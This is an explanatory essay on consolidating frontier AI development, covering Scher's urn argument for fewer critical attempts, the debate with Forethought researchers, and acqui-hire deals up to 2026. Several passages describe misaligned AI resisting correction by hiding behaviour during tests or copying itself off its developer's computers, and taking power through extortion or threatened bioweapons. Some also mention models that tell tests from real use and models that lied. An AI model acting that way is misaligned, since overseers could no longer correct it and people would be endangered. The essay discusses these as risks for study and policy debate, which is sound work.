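# Consolidating frontier AI development to reduce the number of critical attempts

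## What does consolidating frontier AI development mean?

A frontier developer is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Consolidation is any process, planned or not, that leaves fewer separate organisations doing the most dangerous part of that work. It could result from a law, a merger, a pact between companies, a treaty between states, or costs that most would-be developers cannot afford.

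Consolidation mainly interests people who think that building a sufficiently powerful AI is a gamble, and that whoever fails may not get another chance. If they are right, there is an obvious case for letting fewer organisations try. Opponents reply that the remaining developers would hold enormous power, and that having more independent developers makes it more likely that one will find a safe method. The two sides disagree partly about facts and values, and partly because they are counting different things.

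Most of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, though definitions vary. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher define it as a system about as capable as humans across the vast majority of intellectual tasks, such as one that could replace any remote worker. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, uses a stricter definition in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026): AI that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. A treaty that took effect "at AGI" would therefore start earlier under Barnett and Scher's definition than under MacAskill's. Both works also discuss superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as the likely next step.

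### How developers make a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are numbers called model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Engineers produce the weights through training rather than writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training.

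First, developers collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In the next step, pre-training, they run the data through the network, and each time the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make that mistake less likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), is the usual measure of a training run's size. Assembling the data, staff and chips to build a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

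Pre-training produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is unrefined. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reinforce the outputs they want, testing and retraining until they are satisfied with the results. They then connect it to other software, such as a web browser, a memory system or a filter for harmful requests. At first, and sometimes for a long time, the company may let only its own staff use the finished system. To release it, the company can sell access while keeping the weights private, or publish the weights, after which nobody can recall them. The company then updates the model, usually without repeating pre-training.

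According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in AI capabilities since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power when they are used. A model that was harmless at the end of pre-training may therefore become dangerous later, without another giant training run to alert a regulator. Outsiders also cannot easily see how a company uses its models internally, and a model with access to the company's own computers could do serious damage before its release to customers.

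### Why a failure might not be correctable

When an ordinary AI product misbehaves, its developer can withdraw it, retrain it and try again, because the system can't prevent the withdrawal. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. If it were capable enough, it might have reason to resist correction, by hiding its behaviour during tests or by copying itself to computers its developer does not control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this, but that relevant capabilities, such as autonomous operation, were improving. It also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use,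 which makes passing a test less reassuring.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who has long been pessimistic on the subject, uses space probes to explain the problem in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 lander on Mars to accept software updates by radio, so that they could repair it from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update meant to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, so they could not fix the mistake. An AI that could stop its developers from switching it off would also leave them unable to fix their mistakes and, unlike the lander, might be working against them.

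Second, Yudkowsky argues that developers can experiment safely only on AI too weak to do irreparable harm. If such an AI reasons correctly, it will conclude that a bid for power would fail, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a stronger successor would behave. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion.

Many alignment researchers think Yudkowsky overstates the difficulty. Readers commenting on his post collected older objections from several of them. Paul Christiano expected experiments and trial and error to teach researchers a great deal about alignment. Sam Marks pointed out that AI systems may attempt deception before they are good at it, which would give developers failures to learn from. Yudkowsky's defenders agreed that developers can learn from weaker systems, but said the issue is whether enough of those lessons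 carry over to stronger ones. The Viking story is good evidence that engineers can lose the means of repair, but it doesn't show how often AI developers would.

### Critical attempts, and why developers are a different count

A critical attempt is building or running an AI system powerful enough that, if its safety measures fail, the failure may not be correctable. An attempt can be critical even if it is unlikely to fail. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a bottle of water. The first sip is a critical try with respect to whether the water contains deadly poison, but people drink it anyway because it almost certainly doesn't. The case for fewer critical attempts therefore also depends on each one carrying an appreciable chance of disaster.

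Carlsmith uses a stricter condition for the first critical try, the moment when AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. One AI agent might be able to do this alone, or a group might be able to do it only if its members cooperated or if many of them happened to seek power at around the same time. He thinks the first case can be avoided if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to any single system, but that the other two are much harder to avoid. The group cases make attempts harder to count, because a group could include systems from several companies, none of them dangerous alone. He adds that people may not know when a first critical try is under way, and that more critical tries may follow it.

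Suppose one company trains a model past the danger point in spring and uses it for its own research. In summer it trains the model further, making it markedly more capable, and by winter it is running a larger successor. That company has made at least three critical attempts, while its five rivals, whose models fall well short of the danger point, have made none. If those rivals merge, the number of frontier developers drops from six to two, but the number of critical attempts does not change.

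Where one attempt ends and the next begins is partly a judgement call. A useful suggestion from the same discussion is that the less a try resembles all previous tries put together, the more it counts as a "first" try. On this view, restarting a system that has run safely for a month adds little new risk, while switching on a much more capable successor adds a lot.

Consolidation can make a critical attempt happen sooner. MacAskill's proposed international project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He accepts that this would speed up AI development, but thinks it is worthwhile because the project could then stop and start as it saw fit.

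### From many developers to none

The proposals differ most visibly in how many frontier developers they would leave.

The mildest form of consolidation leaves many developers in place but requires them to get a licence from a public body before they train or release certain models. The best-known call for such a body came in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a licensing agency. Licensing need not shrink the industry, and it reduces critical attempts only if the licensing body is willing to refuse applications.

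Frontier AI development could consolidate into a few developers through mergers, agreements between companies, or cost alone. OpenAI is the best-known advocate of voluntary consolidation. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. Cost alone may reduce the number of developers, though perhaps not to one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that if the revenues from AGI are more than double the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenues and both still cover their costs. Competition law also discourages monopoly.

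Consolidating to one developer per bloc would mean a national project, in which a government brings its country's leading developers into a single state-backed effort. The most prominent advocate of this idea is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Barnett and Scher examine the American version and reject it as extremely dangerous. As they describe it, the project would seek an advantage decisive enough to shut down competing projects elsewhere, so having one developer per bloc could lead to having only one in the world, through force or the threat of it.

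The peaceful route to a single frontier AI project worldwide is a treaty under which states pool their frontier training in a joint project and ban it everywhere else. MacAskill is among the leading advocates of such a treaty. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that older proposals of this kind were mostly modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project or on CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill prefers Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as a model. His plan starts with nine founding countries, not including China, so it would produce a single project only if the countries outside it also agreed to stop training frontier models. He considers a project led by the United Nations more legitimate but less feasible.

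In the most extreme form of consolidation, an enforceable international moratorium stops everyone from building frontier AI for a time. Its best-known advocates are at MIRI, including Barnett and Scher of the technical governance team. They call it the Halt and think it might last decades. Because they see too little political will for it at present, they are first asking for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let the world stop dangerous AI projects if it decided to. They mostly leave open what would come after a Halt, though they mention a single collaborative project like CERN as one possibility.

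Barnett and Scher also discuss an arrangement that does not fit on this scale, in which great powers keep each other's AI projects below a dangerous level by threatening to sabotage them. If the threats worked, there could be many developers and no critical attempts, even without licences or treaties.

### Two meanings of "centralised"

Forethought's researchers call AI development "centralised" only when one project does the pre-training. Other companies might still adapt that project's models and compete to sell access to them. Development is not centralised in this sense if several companies train their own models, even if each needs a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable one. The researchers also do not count heavy government involvement as centralisation, since a state can work through defence contracts and public-private partnerships.

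Some people who want fewer critical attempts find this definition too narrow. They regard the important decisions as already centralised if one authority decides who may train which models and how, even if many companies do the training. They also count a worldwide ban on frontier training as centralisation, although it would leave no frontier projects.

Forethought's usage is about who has the most capable models, so it suits concerns about concentrated power. The broader usage is about who can forbid a critical attempt. If three companies work under a strict regulator, the regulator can forbid attempts by all of them, and having powerful models in three separate organisations still offers some protection against any one of them dominating. Forethought's usage also defines consolidation by pre-training, which is a weakness when the concern is critical attempts. Because so much capability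 now comes from later training, one project could do all the pre-training while a dozen companies refined its models, and some of those companies might make critical attempts of their own. Forethought's suggested version, in which the companies receive models somewhat behind the best, would make this less likely but would not rule it out.

People who seem to disagree about "centralisation" may only be using the word differently. Someone who opposes it in Forethought's sense may support a regulator that can block any training run, and someone who advocates it in the broad sense may want only such a regulator. It is clearer to say "single project" when only one organisation may train the most capable models, and "licensing regime" when several may do so with permission.

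## Why would fewer developers mean a lower chance of catastrophe?

The main argument for consolidation comes from probability, and the clearest statement of it is a comment under a blog post. In December 2024 Forethought published its case against a single Western AGI project on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. Aaron Scher, who later co-wrote the paper by Barnett and Scher discussed above, replied that the post had missed something. He asked readers to imagine an urn full of possible AIs, and argued roughly as follows:

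1. Building any particular AGI is like drawing a ball from the urn. Some balls are aligned AIs, which pursue the goals their developers intended, and some are misaligned.
2. More AGI projects means more draws, because more organisations are drawing and they have no common procedure for deciding to stop.
3. Drawing a misaligned AI does more harm than drawing an aligned one does good, because destroying humanity or taking control of it is easier than protecting it.
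4. So the world should make as few draws as it can, and should raise the share of aligned balls as far as it can.

The argument doesn't depend on any particular share of misaligned balls. Scher expected to disagree with Forethought about that share, and he thought it would change as alignment research improved. The argument also doesn't depend on companies racing each other. Racing increases the risk because companies that cut corners put more misaligned balls in the urn, and companies afraid of losing draw more often. But even without that pressure, five developers would make more draws than one developer working at the same pace.

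He would prefer a slow and tightly controlled process. Developers would inspect each ball closely and have any aligned AIs do alignment research, which would improve the mix in the urn. They would draw again only when they were confident they would not get a misaligned AI.

Premise 2 needs qualifying, because one busy project can make as many critical attempts as several companies. A single project gives someone the authority to stop everyone, but this reduces the number of attempts only if that person is willing to use that authority.

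### Bostrom's urn and the unilateralist's curse

In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compared invention to drawing balls from an urn of possible technologies. White balls are technologies that greatly improve human welfare, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, a popular version of the argument, treats nuclear weapons as a grey ball because they are terrible but turned out to be hard to make. If anyone could have made one from glass, metal and an electric current, civilisation might not have survived.

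Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology devastation becomes almost certain unless civilisation has left the "semi-anarchic default condition", his term for a world with little capacity for preventive policing, little global governance and people with a very wide range of motives. He concludes that stabilising a vulnerable world would take far stronger policing and global governance.

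Scher adapts Bostrom's urn so that each ball is an individual AI system instead of a whole technology. In Bostrom's version, once somebody draws a black ball, everyone is in danger from anyone who can use that technology, so it hardly matters who drew it. In Scher's, two companies can draw different balls, so holding back from a draw does some good even after others have drawn safely. *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is closer to Bostrom's version. It describes a future in which unsafe AGI is much easier to build than safe AGI, knowledge of how to build it spreads quickly, and individuals can get enough computing power. Merging the leading companies would do little good in that future, because most dangerous attempts would come from other people.

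Scher noticed that his argument resembles the unilateralist's curse, and explained why it is different. The curse arises when several people could each take the same action but disagree about whether it is a good idea. Suppose five laboratories know how to make a dangerous virus, and four think publishing the method would do more harm than good. If the fifth underestimates the harm and publishes, the restraint of the other four achieves nothing. The more laboratories there are, the more likely it is that one will misjudge the harm badly enough to publish.

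Unlike the unilateralist's curse, the urn argument does not require anyone to misjudge the risk. All five developers could agree that an attempt carries a 5% risk, and if they all went ahead, the world would run that risk five times. Laboratories could escape the curse by agreeing to publish only if most of them approved, but five developers who all voted to build AGI would still make five attempts.

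### The arithmetic

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt ends in catastrophe, and *n* the number of attempts. Each attempt goes well with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, they all go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Scher mentioned a 5% risk as an example and did not offer it as an estimate. With that figure, the formula gives these results:

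| Arrangement | Critical attempts | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, one attempt | 1 | 5% |
| One developer, four attempts | 4 | 18.5% |
| Five developers, one attempt each | 5 | 22.6% |
| Five developers, four attempts each | 20 | 64.2% |
| One developer, twenty attempts | 20 | 64.2% |

Replacing five developers who make four attempts each with one developer who makes four would cut the risk from 64.2% to 18.5%. If the remaining developer makes all twenty attempts itself, the risk stays at 64.2%.

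The benefit of consolidation also depends on *p*, the risk per attempt. If *p* were 0.1%, going from five attempts to one would lower the total risk from about 0.5% to 0.1%. If *p* were 95%, it would lower the total from near certainty to 95%. The gain is largest at intermediate values, such as one in three, where the total falls from about 87% to 33%. So people who think AGI is either nearly safe or nearly hopeless have fairly little to gain from having one project instead of five. This fits with MIRI's preference for a halt, since a pessimist gains far more from having no attempts than from having one.

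A single project might also be more dangerous per attempt than the companies it replaced. Call its risk per attempt *q*. If every developer makes one attempt, a single project is safer than five rivals only when

*q* < 1 − (1 − *p*)^5

With *p* at 5%, the break-even point is 22.6%. A single project could be more than four times as dangerous per attempt as each of five separate companies and still carry less total risk, but above 22.6% the five companies would be safer. The break-even point stays the same if every developer makes four attempts, because the number of attempts quadruples in both cases.

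The break-even risk is the risk per attempt at which a single project would be as likely to cause a catastrophe as the rivals it replaced. It falls if the project makes more attempts than each rival would have made. If the rivals would have made twenty attempts in total, each with a 5% chance of catastrophe, a single project that made ten would break even at 9.75% per attempt. One that made all twenty would break even at 5%, so it would have to be at least as careful as the companies it replaced. This calculation doesn't show whether a single project would be more or less careful.

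Scher applied the same reasoning to the theft of model weights, which matters here because a thief could then make attempts of its own. Suppose a spy has a 50% chance of stealing from a single project. If there are instead three companies with separate security, and the spy has a 50% chance against each, it succeeds at least once 87.5% of the time. Even if splitting the effort cuts each chance to one in three, the spy still succeeds about 70% of the time. Scher said he made these numbers up, and he assumed that the three companies' models were about equally capable.

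Forethought's researchers agree that a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but they think rival states would try harder and sooner. In Scher's example, that extra effort would have to raise a spy's chance of stealing the single project's weights from 50% to more than 70% before three companies would be safer. Forethought's researchers add that a single project might employ more people than the separate companies combined, which would give spies more people to recruit.

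### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula is correct only if *p* is the same for every attempt. Developers may learn from each attempt that goes well. If the risk started at 5% and halved each time, the total risk over four attempts would be about 9%, about half the figure in the table. But later systems will be more capable, which could make their failures more likely or harder to contain. If the risk doubled each time, from 5% to 40%, the total over four attempts would be 59%.

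Nobody knows what *p* is, and this uncertainty affects the total risk from repeated attempts. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, in which case attempts carry no risk, or hard, in which case each carries a 10% risk. The risk from a single attempt is then 5%, as before, but the risk from twenty is about 44% instead of 64%, because there is a 50% chance that none of them is dangerous. Each safe attempt would also be some evidence that alignment is easy, so a developer who had survived ten could reasonably worry less about the eleventh.

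For consolidation to lower the risk, the attempts must also be independent of each other. Developers who use the same methods may share the same flaw. If all five were bound to succeed or fail together, their five attempts would carry the same risk as one, and consolidation would not reduce it.

Lastly, the formula assumes that a successful attempt doesn't reduce the risk of later ones. But an aligned AI might find flaws in other systems, defend against them or do research that makes later attempts safer. Suppose each safe attempt had a one-in-five chance of producing something that removed the danger from all later attempts. With a 5% risk per attempt until then, the total risk over twenty successive attempts would be about 21% instead of 64%. Because of Premise 3, Scher doesn't expect successes to help that much.

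### Is attack easier than defence?

Scher claims that if one group tried to destroy humanity and another with similar resources tried to protect it, the destroyers would win. He calls his reasons intuitions. Unlike AIs, people die easily and can't come back. People care so much about their families that threats against a fairly small number of them might be enough to win control. Terrorists and assassins often succeed, and he puts the share of US presidents assassinated in office at 8%. Biotechnology and autonomous weapons seem to him to favour the attacker. He grants that killing everyone with current technology would be hard, but thinks an AI could take power by extortion instead.

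The historical examples are weaker evidence than he needs. They show that attackers can do great harm to people trying to prevent it, but the United States kept its system of government after every assassination, and terrorists have rarely taken power through their attacks. He does add that a few attacks cause most terrorism deaths, so a much more capable attacker might do far more damage than the average attack would lead us to expect.

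Aligned AIs with a large enough lead in computing power could win even if attack is more effective than defence. If attack were ten times as effective for the same amount of computing power, aligned AIs with a hundred times as much should still win. Scher puts attack's advantage in new weapons technologies at "Maybe not 1000:1, but definitely not 1:1." A lead in computing power would not make up for that advantage against attacks that take few resources to carry out, such as releasing an engineered virus.

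Some researchers think aligned AIs could keep their share of influence by copying whatever strategies misaligned AIs use to gain it. Paul Christiano, who has examined this "strategy-stealing assumption", listed many ways it could fail but concluded that it was basically true. Scher found the failures on that list more convincing than the conclusion. Copying a rival works well enough for making money or building data centres, but it works badly against an AI that threatens to release a virus, because threatening to release a second virus wouldn't protect anyone from the first.

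In a separate comment, Scher gave a probably better argument. He expects superintelligent AIs to fit about a hundred years of technological progress into five, including many very lethal technologies. Aligned AIs would have to find a defence against each one in time, while a misaligned AI would need only one that they had missed. If there were ten such technologies, and defenders had a 95% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one got through would be about 40%. He adds that humanity has survived nuclear weapons so far, but with a few very close calls. This argument requires only one technology to favour the attacker, so it can hold even if defenders have the advantage in most of the others.

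Scher thinks some defences would work. Aligned AIs, or the people who controlled them, could destroy advanced computing facilities, restrict who uses them, or enforce a worldwide ban on developing advanced AI. But most of these defences amount to centralised control of AI development, so he counts them in favour of consolidation. Without such defences, he doesn't think it would help much to build an aligned AI three months before somebody else builds a misaligned one.

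### Can one good project save the rest?

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's post, both answered him. Hadshar said that more projects also mean more attempts at getting alignment right. She was not convinced that going from one project to two or three would do harm on balance, and she was more worried about a misaligned AI with no rivals than about one in a world that also had powerful aligned AIs.

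Davidson went further, describing Scher's argument as "one bad apple spoils the bunch" and writing that it was also plausible that one good apple saves it. He suggested that a single responsible company could find a general solution to alignment and share it, or produce convincing experimental evidence that standard training methods lead to AIs that seek power. Or it could show that a company can follow strict safety practices and still make money, which would leave its competitors without an excuse.

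He also said he would expect better odds with five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than with one project that had a 40% chance of solving it. The average success rate is 40% in both cases, so people who accept these numbers can still disagree about which is better, depending on how they think aligned and misaligned AIs would affect each other. If one aligned AI is enough to protect everyone, the five projects are certain to be safe, while the single project is safe 40% of the time. If one misaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, the five projects are certain to end in one, while the single project still has a 40% chance of avoiding it.

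Scher replied that, if Davidson's three events happened, they would have a 75%, 30% and 20% chance respectively of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe. He thought sharing a solution to alignment would help most, but companies would have to give valuable secrets to their competitors, and their record did not suggest that they would. Convincing evidence of danger would help if it led governments to stop the other companies, but he would call that centralisation. If it only persuaded the leading companies to be careful, there might be one to three years before others caught up. As for safety practices, he thought most of the policies companies had published were weak.

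Davidson said that keeping one of the top five companies at random and closing the others would make experimental research showing whether AIs scheme against their developers less likely. He thought such research could change attitudes throughout the industry. Scher wrote that this reply had made him more optimistic, though he still expected murky results and disagreement among experts.

They also disagreed about whether customers would reward a company that could prove its AI was aligned. Davidson thought they would, because an AI that might betray its users is bad for those users. He thought people who couldn't follow the technical argument could rely on a regulator or a public AI safety institute. Scher guessed that fewer than 500 people could check such an argument. Later, after OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, he said he had become less hopeful about customers. Several companies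 had released models that blatantly lied, and many people, himself included, had switched to them because they were more capable.

Davidson had already conceded in December 2024 that his argument might have a time limit. He thought a good project would help more than a bad one would harm "by a large margin" then and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once superhuman AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. That leaves him closer to Scher than their exchange suggests, because Scher's urn describes attempts made after AI reaches that point. Before then, most failures are correctable, so attempts are not critical, and having many developers gives more chances to learn.

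Researchers at Forethought put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, which they acknowledge is lower than many people's estimates. If that 10% came from five independent developers with one attempt each, each would carry a risk of about 2.1%, and having a single project would lower the total by about eight percentage points. They doubt that consolidation would achieve even this reduction, because they expect a single American project to make China race harder. Someone who thought each developer carried a 20% risk would put the total at 67% for five developers and 20% for one, and would need a much stronger reason to prefer five.

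Hadshar's argument about aligned rivals also has a break-even point, which rises with the number of developers. Suppose again that each developer has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned AI, and that the other developers' aligned AIs sometimes contain it. A lone developer has no rivals to contain its failures, so its risk is the full 5%. Two developers are as safe as one if each can contain half of the other's failures. Five are as safe as one only if rivals contain about four in five failures, and six only if they contain about five in six.

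In his later reply, Davidson said he had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but that two were probably better than six. If he were considering only the risk of misalignment, preferring two projects to one would imply that he thought a single aligned rival could contain more than half of all failures. But he was also weighing the danger of one project holding too much power, so he could prefer two even if he thought a rival could contain fewer than half.

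## Is the AI industry already consolidating on its own?

Davidson would rather have two AI projects than six, but the industry does not appear to be moving in that direction without government action. More companies were training models close to the best in the world in 2026 than in 2023. Several start-ups that trained their own models did lose their founders and researchers to Google, Microsoft or Amazon between 2023 and 2025, but some of the largest of these deals strengthened the buyer's own attempt to build a leading model.

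### Deals and exits from 2023 to 2025

Three US senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), listed most of these deals in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which review US mergers. In the typical deal, which they call a "reverse acqui-hire", a large company hires a start-up's best people and licenses its technology without buying the start-up. The table also includes two events that were not hiring deals. Alphabet, Google's parent company, merged its two AI laboratories, and 01.AI, a Chinese start-up, stopped training its largest models.

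| Date | Companies | Terms | What became of the target | Competition authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Google Brain and DeepMind | Merger inside Alphabet | Became Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models | No change of owner to review |
| March 2024 | Microsoft and Inflection AI | About $650 million; almost all staff moved | Team continued its work at Microsoft; the remaining company turned to business customers | FTC investigated; UK cleared it; EU took no decision |
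| June 2024 | Amazon and Adept | Licence; co-founders and about 66% of staff moved | Turned to software agents instead of larger models | FTC made an informal inquiry |
| August 2024 | Google and Character.AI | Licence; co-founders moved | Kept its chatbot but left the race to train large models | Justice Department investigated |
| Early 2025 | 01.AI | No sale | Sold business products built on other developers' models | None |
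| June 2025 | Meta and Scale AI | Over $14 billion for 49%; chief executive moved | Lost its largest customer and cut staff | Senators asked for scrutiny |
| July 2025 | Google and Windsurf | $2.4 billion; licence, chief executive, a co-founder and researchers | Cognition AI bought the rest | Senators asked for scrutiny |
| December 2025 | Nvidia and Groq | $20 billion; licence, founder and engineers | A successor company continues without most of the engineers | Justice Department is investigating |

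Of these companies, only Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and 01.AI had been training large general models and then lost their teams or gave up. Scale AI prepared training data for other developers, Windsurf made a coding assistant, and Groq designed chips, so none of them was a frontier developer. Google Brain and DeepMind merged into one laboratory, but Alphabet already owned both and could have stopped either.

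A buyer can change a company a great deal without taking a majority stake, as Meta did with Scale AI. Google had been Scale's largest customer, but it left because it regarded Scale as part of Meta, and other customers left too. Within weeks of the deal, Scale cut 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors.

### How a hiring deal works

Buying a failed start-up for its staff is an old practice. As the law firm Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026) explains, the newer version usually involves no formal purchase at all. It goes roughly like this:

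1. **The staff move.** The buyer offers jobs to the founders and most of the research team. The start-up might sue, so the buyer pays for its consent. According to the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, Microsoft paid Inflection $30 million for a promise not to sue over the lost staff.
2. **The buyer licenses the technology.** Most of the money goes here: $620 million in Inflection's case. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up still owns its technology and may license it to others.
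3. **The investors get their money.** Inflection used the licence fee to pay off its investors, who might otherwise have waited years for a sale.
4. **The shell remains.** The start-up keeps its name, its remaining staff and whatever business it can still run.
5. **Nobody asks for permission.** US law covers purchases of shares or assets, and companies must report most deals worth more than $133.9 million before completing them. The buyers say they have bought neither.

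The Groq deal followed this pattern on a much larger scale. Two former Groq engineers sued the company's directors in October 2026. According to their complaint, as summarised in National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq’s “It’s Really Not a Merger” Business Deal Draws Delaware Fiduciary-Duty Suit* (2026), the licence was worth $17 billion and the stock for departing employees $3 billion. The engineers allege that Groq's board looked for other bidders only after Nvidia had the technology and the team, and that none of the 36 parties it contacted made a compelling offer for the rest. Even so, the successor company later raised money at a valuation of $3.5 billion. The plaintiffs cite this as evidence that insiders had cashed out small shareholders at too low a price, but it also suggests that the company left behind by such a deal is not always a "shell".

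The legal argument for not reporting these deals can be challenged. The senators point to a federal rule that requires authorities to disregard any device meant to avoid a filing and to judge the substance of the transaction. In March 2026 the FTC's top antitrust official said that such deals appear designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). But the authorities may hear of a deal only after it is complete, when a court could cancel a licence but could hardly order researchers back to their former employer. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told MLex (2026) that completed deals can be difficult to unwind.

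### How competition authorities responded

In the clearest ruling, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that hiring a team can count as a merger, because AI technology goes out of date quickly and the people who develop it are the core of the business. The decisive fact in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) was that the team took its know-how to Microsoft and could carry on with its existing plans there. The CMA cleared the deal anyway, because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users and its rivals did not see it as much of a threat. Pi's general abilities were broadly comparable to those of many competitors, so a developer can be technically capable and still too small for a merger authority to protect.

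The European Commission also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger, ThePrint reported, but it could no longer rule on it after a court decision. Seven EU countries had asked the Commission to review the deal. On 3 September 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that countries cannot refer a deal that they have no power to review themselves, and all seven withdrew their requests (European Commission, 2024). Some countries can still call in small deals under their own laws and refer them to the Commission. Italy did this with Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai, and Nvidia challenged the resulting EU review in court. In the 18 months after that referral, the Commission accepted no others of this kind, according to the law firm Weil (2026).

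Besides the US inquiries listed in the table, the Justice Department has asked about Nvidia's planned $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share models. Cherney, Dastin and Godoy (2026), in *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidias purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, report that officials want to know whether Nvidia would gain control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reports that the department is also examining whether Nvidia structured that deal to avoid review.

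These authorities judge mergers by their effect on competition, not on catastrophic risk. They therefore have most reason to oppose a merger between two leading developers and tend to allow the sale of a struggling start-up, even though, by Scher's urn argument, the merger might prevent far more critical attempts. Competition law also constrains agreements between rivals, so AI companies have sought an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports.

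### Who joined while others left

New developers have entered the field as older ones have given up. Former OpenAI leaders founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Meta set up a new laboratory to pursue superintelligence, put Scale AI's chief executive in charge, and released a competitive model called Muse Spark in April 2026. In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have all trained strong models.

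High training costs have not shut out Chinese developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scores 149.7, and Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh as much training compute. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but only a large overestimate would account for the whole difference in compute. Epoch also found that since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months, and at times by as little as four. So the cost of setting new records may push companies out even as earlier results become cheaper to match.

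In August 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant. The deal was one of the largest acquisitions of the year, and it strengthened a challenger to OpenAI and Anthropic. *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026) reports that SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, early in the year and renamed the AI business SpaceXAI in July. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Cursor's team will gain access to SpaceX's large stock of AI chips, and that the two companies had already launched a joint model, Grok 4.5. SpaceX also sells data centre capacity to two other frontier developers, Anthropic and Google.

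Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which Nvidia expects to complete in the first half of 2027, would not change the number of frontier developers. It would mainly affect who controls model distribution.

### Frontier developers in 2023 and 2026

One simple rule that works for both years is to count a developer as frontier if its best model scores at least as high as the world's best model did six months earlier.

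At the end of 2023, the bar was OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March. According to Epoch AI, no model overtook GPT-4 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, so OpenAI was the only frontier developer. In June 2026 the bar was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, from the previous December, with a score of 154.7. These are the best scores Epoch lists for nine leading developers:

| Developer | Best model by mid-June 2026 | Score | Clears the bar of 154.7? |
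|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | Yes |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | Just misses |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | No |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | No |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | No |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | No |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | No |

By this rule, the number of frontier developers rose from one to three. Meta misses the cutoff by less than 0.2 points, and Epoch's scores are uncertain by several points, so a count of four is just as defensible. If the cutoff were GPT-5's 150.0, the best score about ten months earlier, there would be seven.

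Comparing today with 2023 exaggerates the increase in leading companies. GPT-4 led for 352 days, more than three times as long as any model since, so a count taken then was bound to be low. A count of companies trying to catch up would have included Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, which were all training models at the time. The index also leaves out unreleased models, which could be more dangerous than any on the list. Still, it is hard to describe the top of the industry as consolidating when it has grown from one company to three or four.

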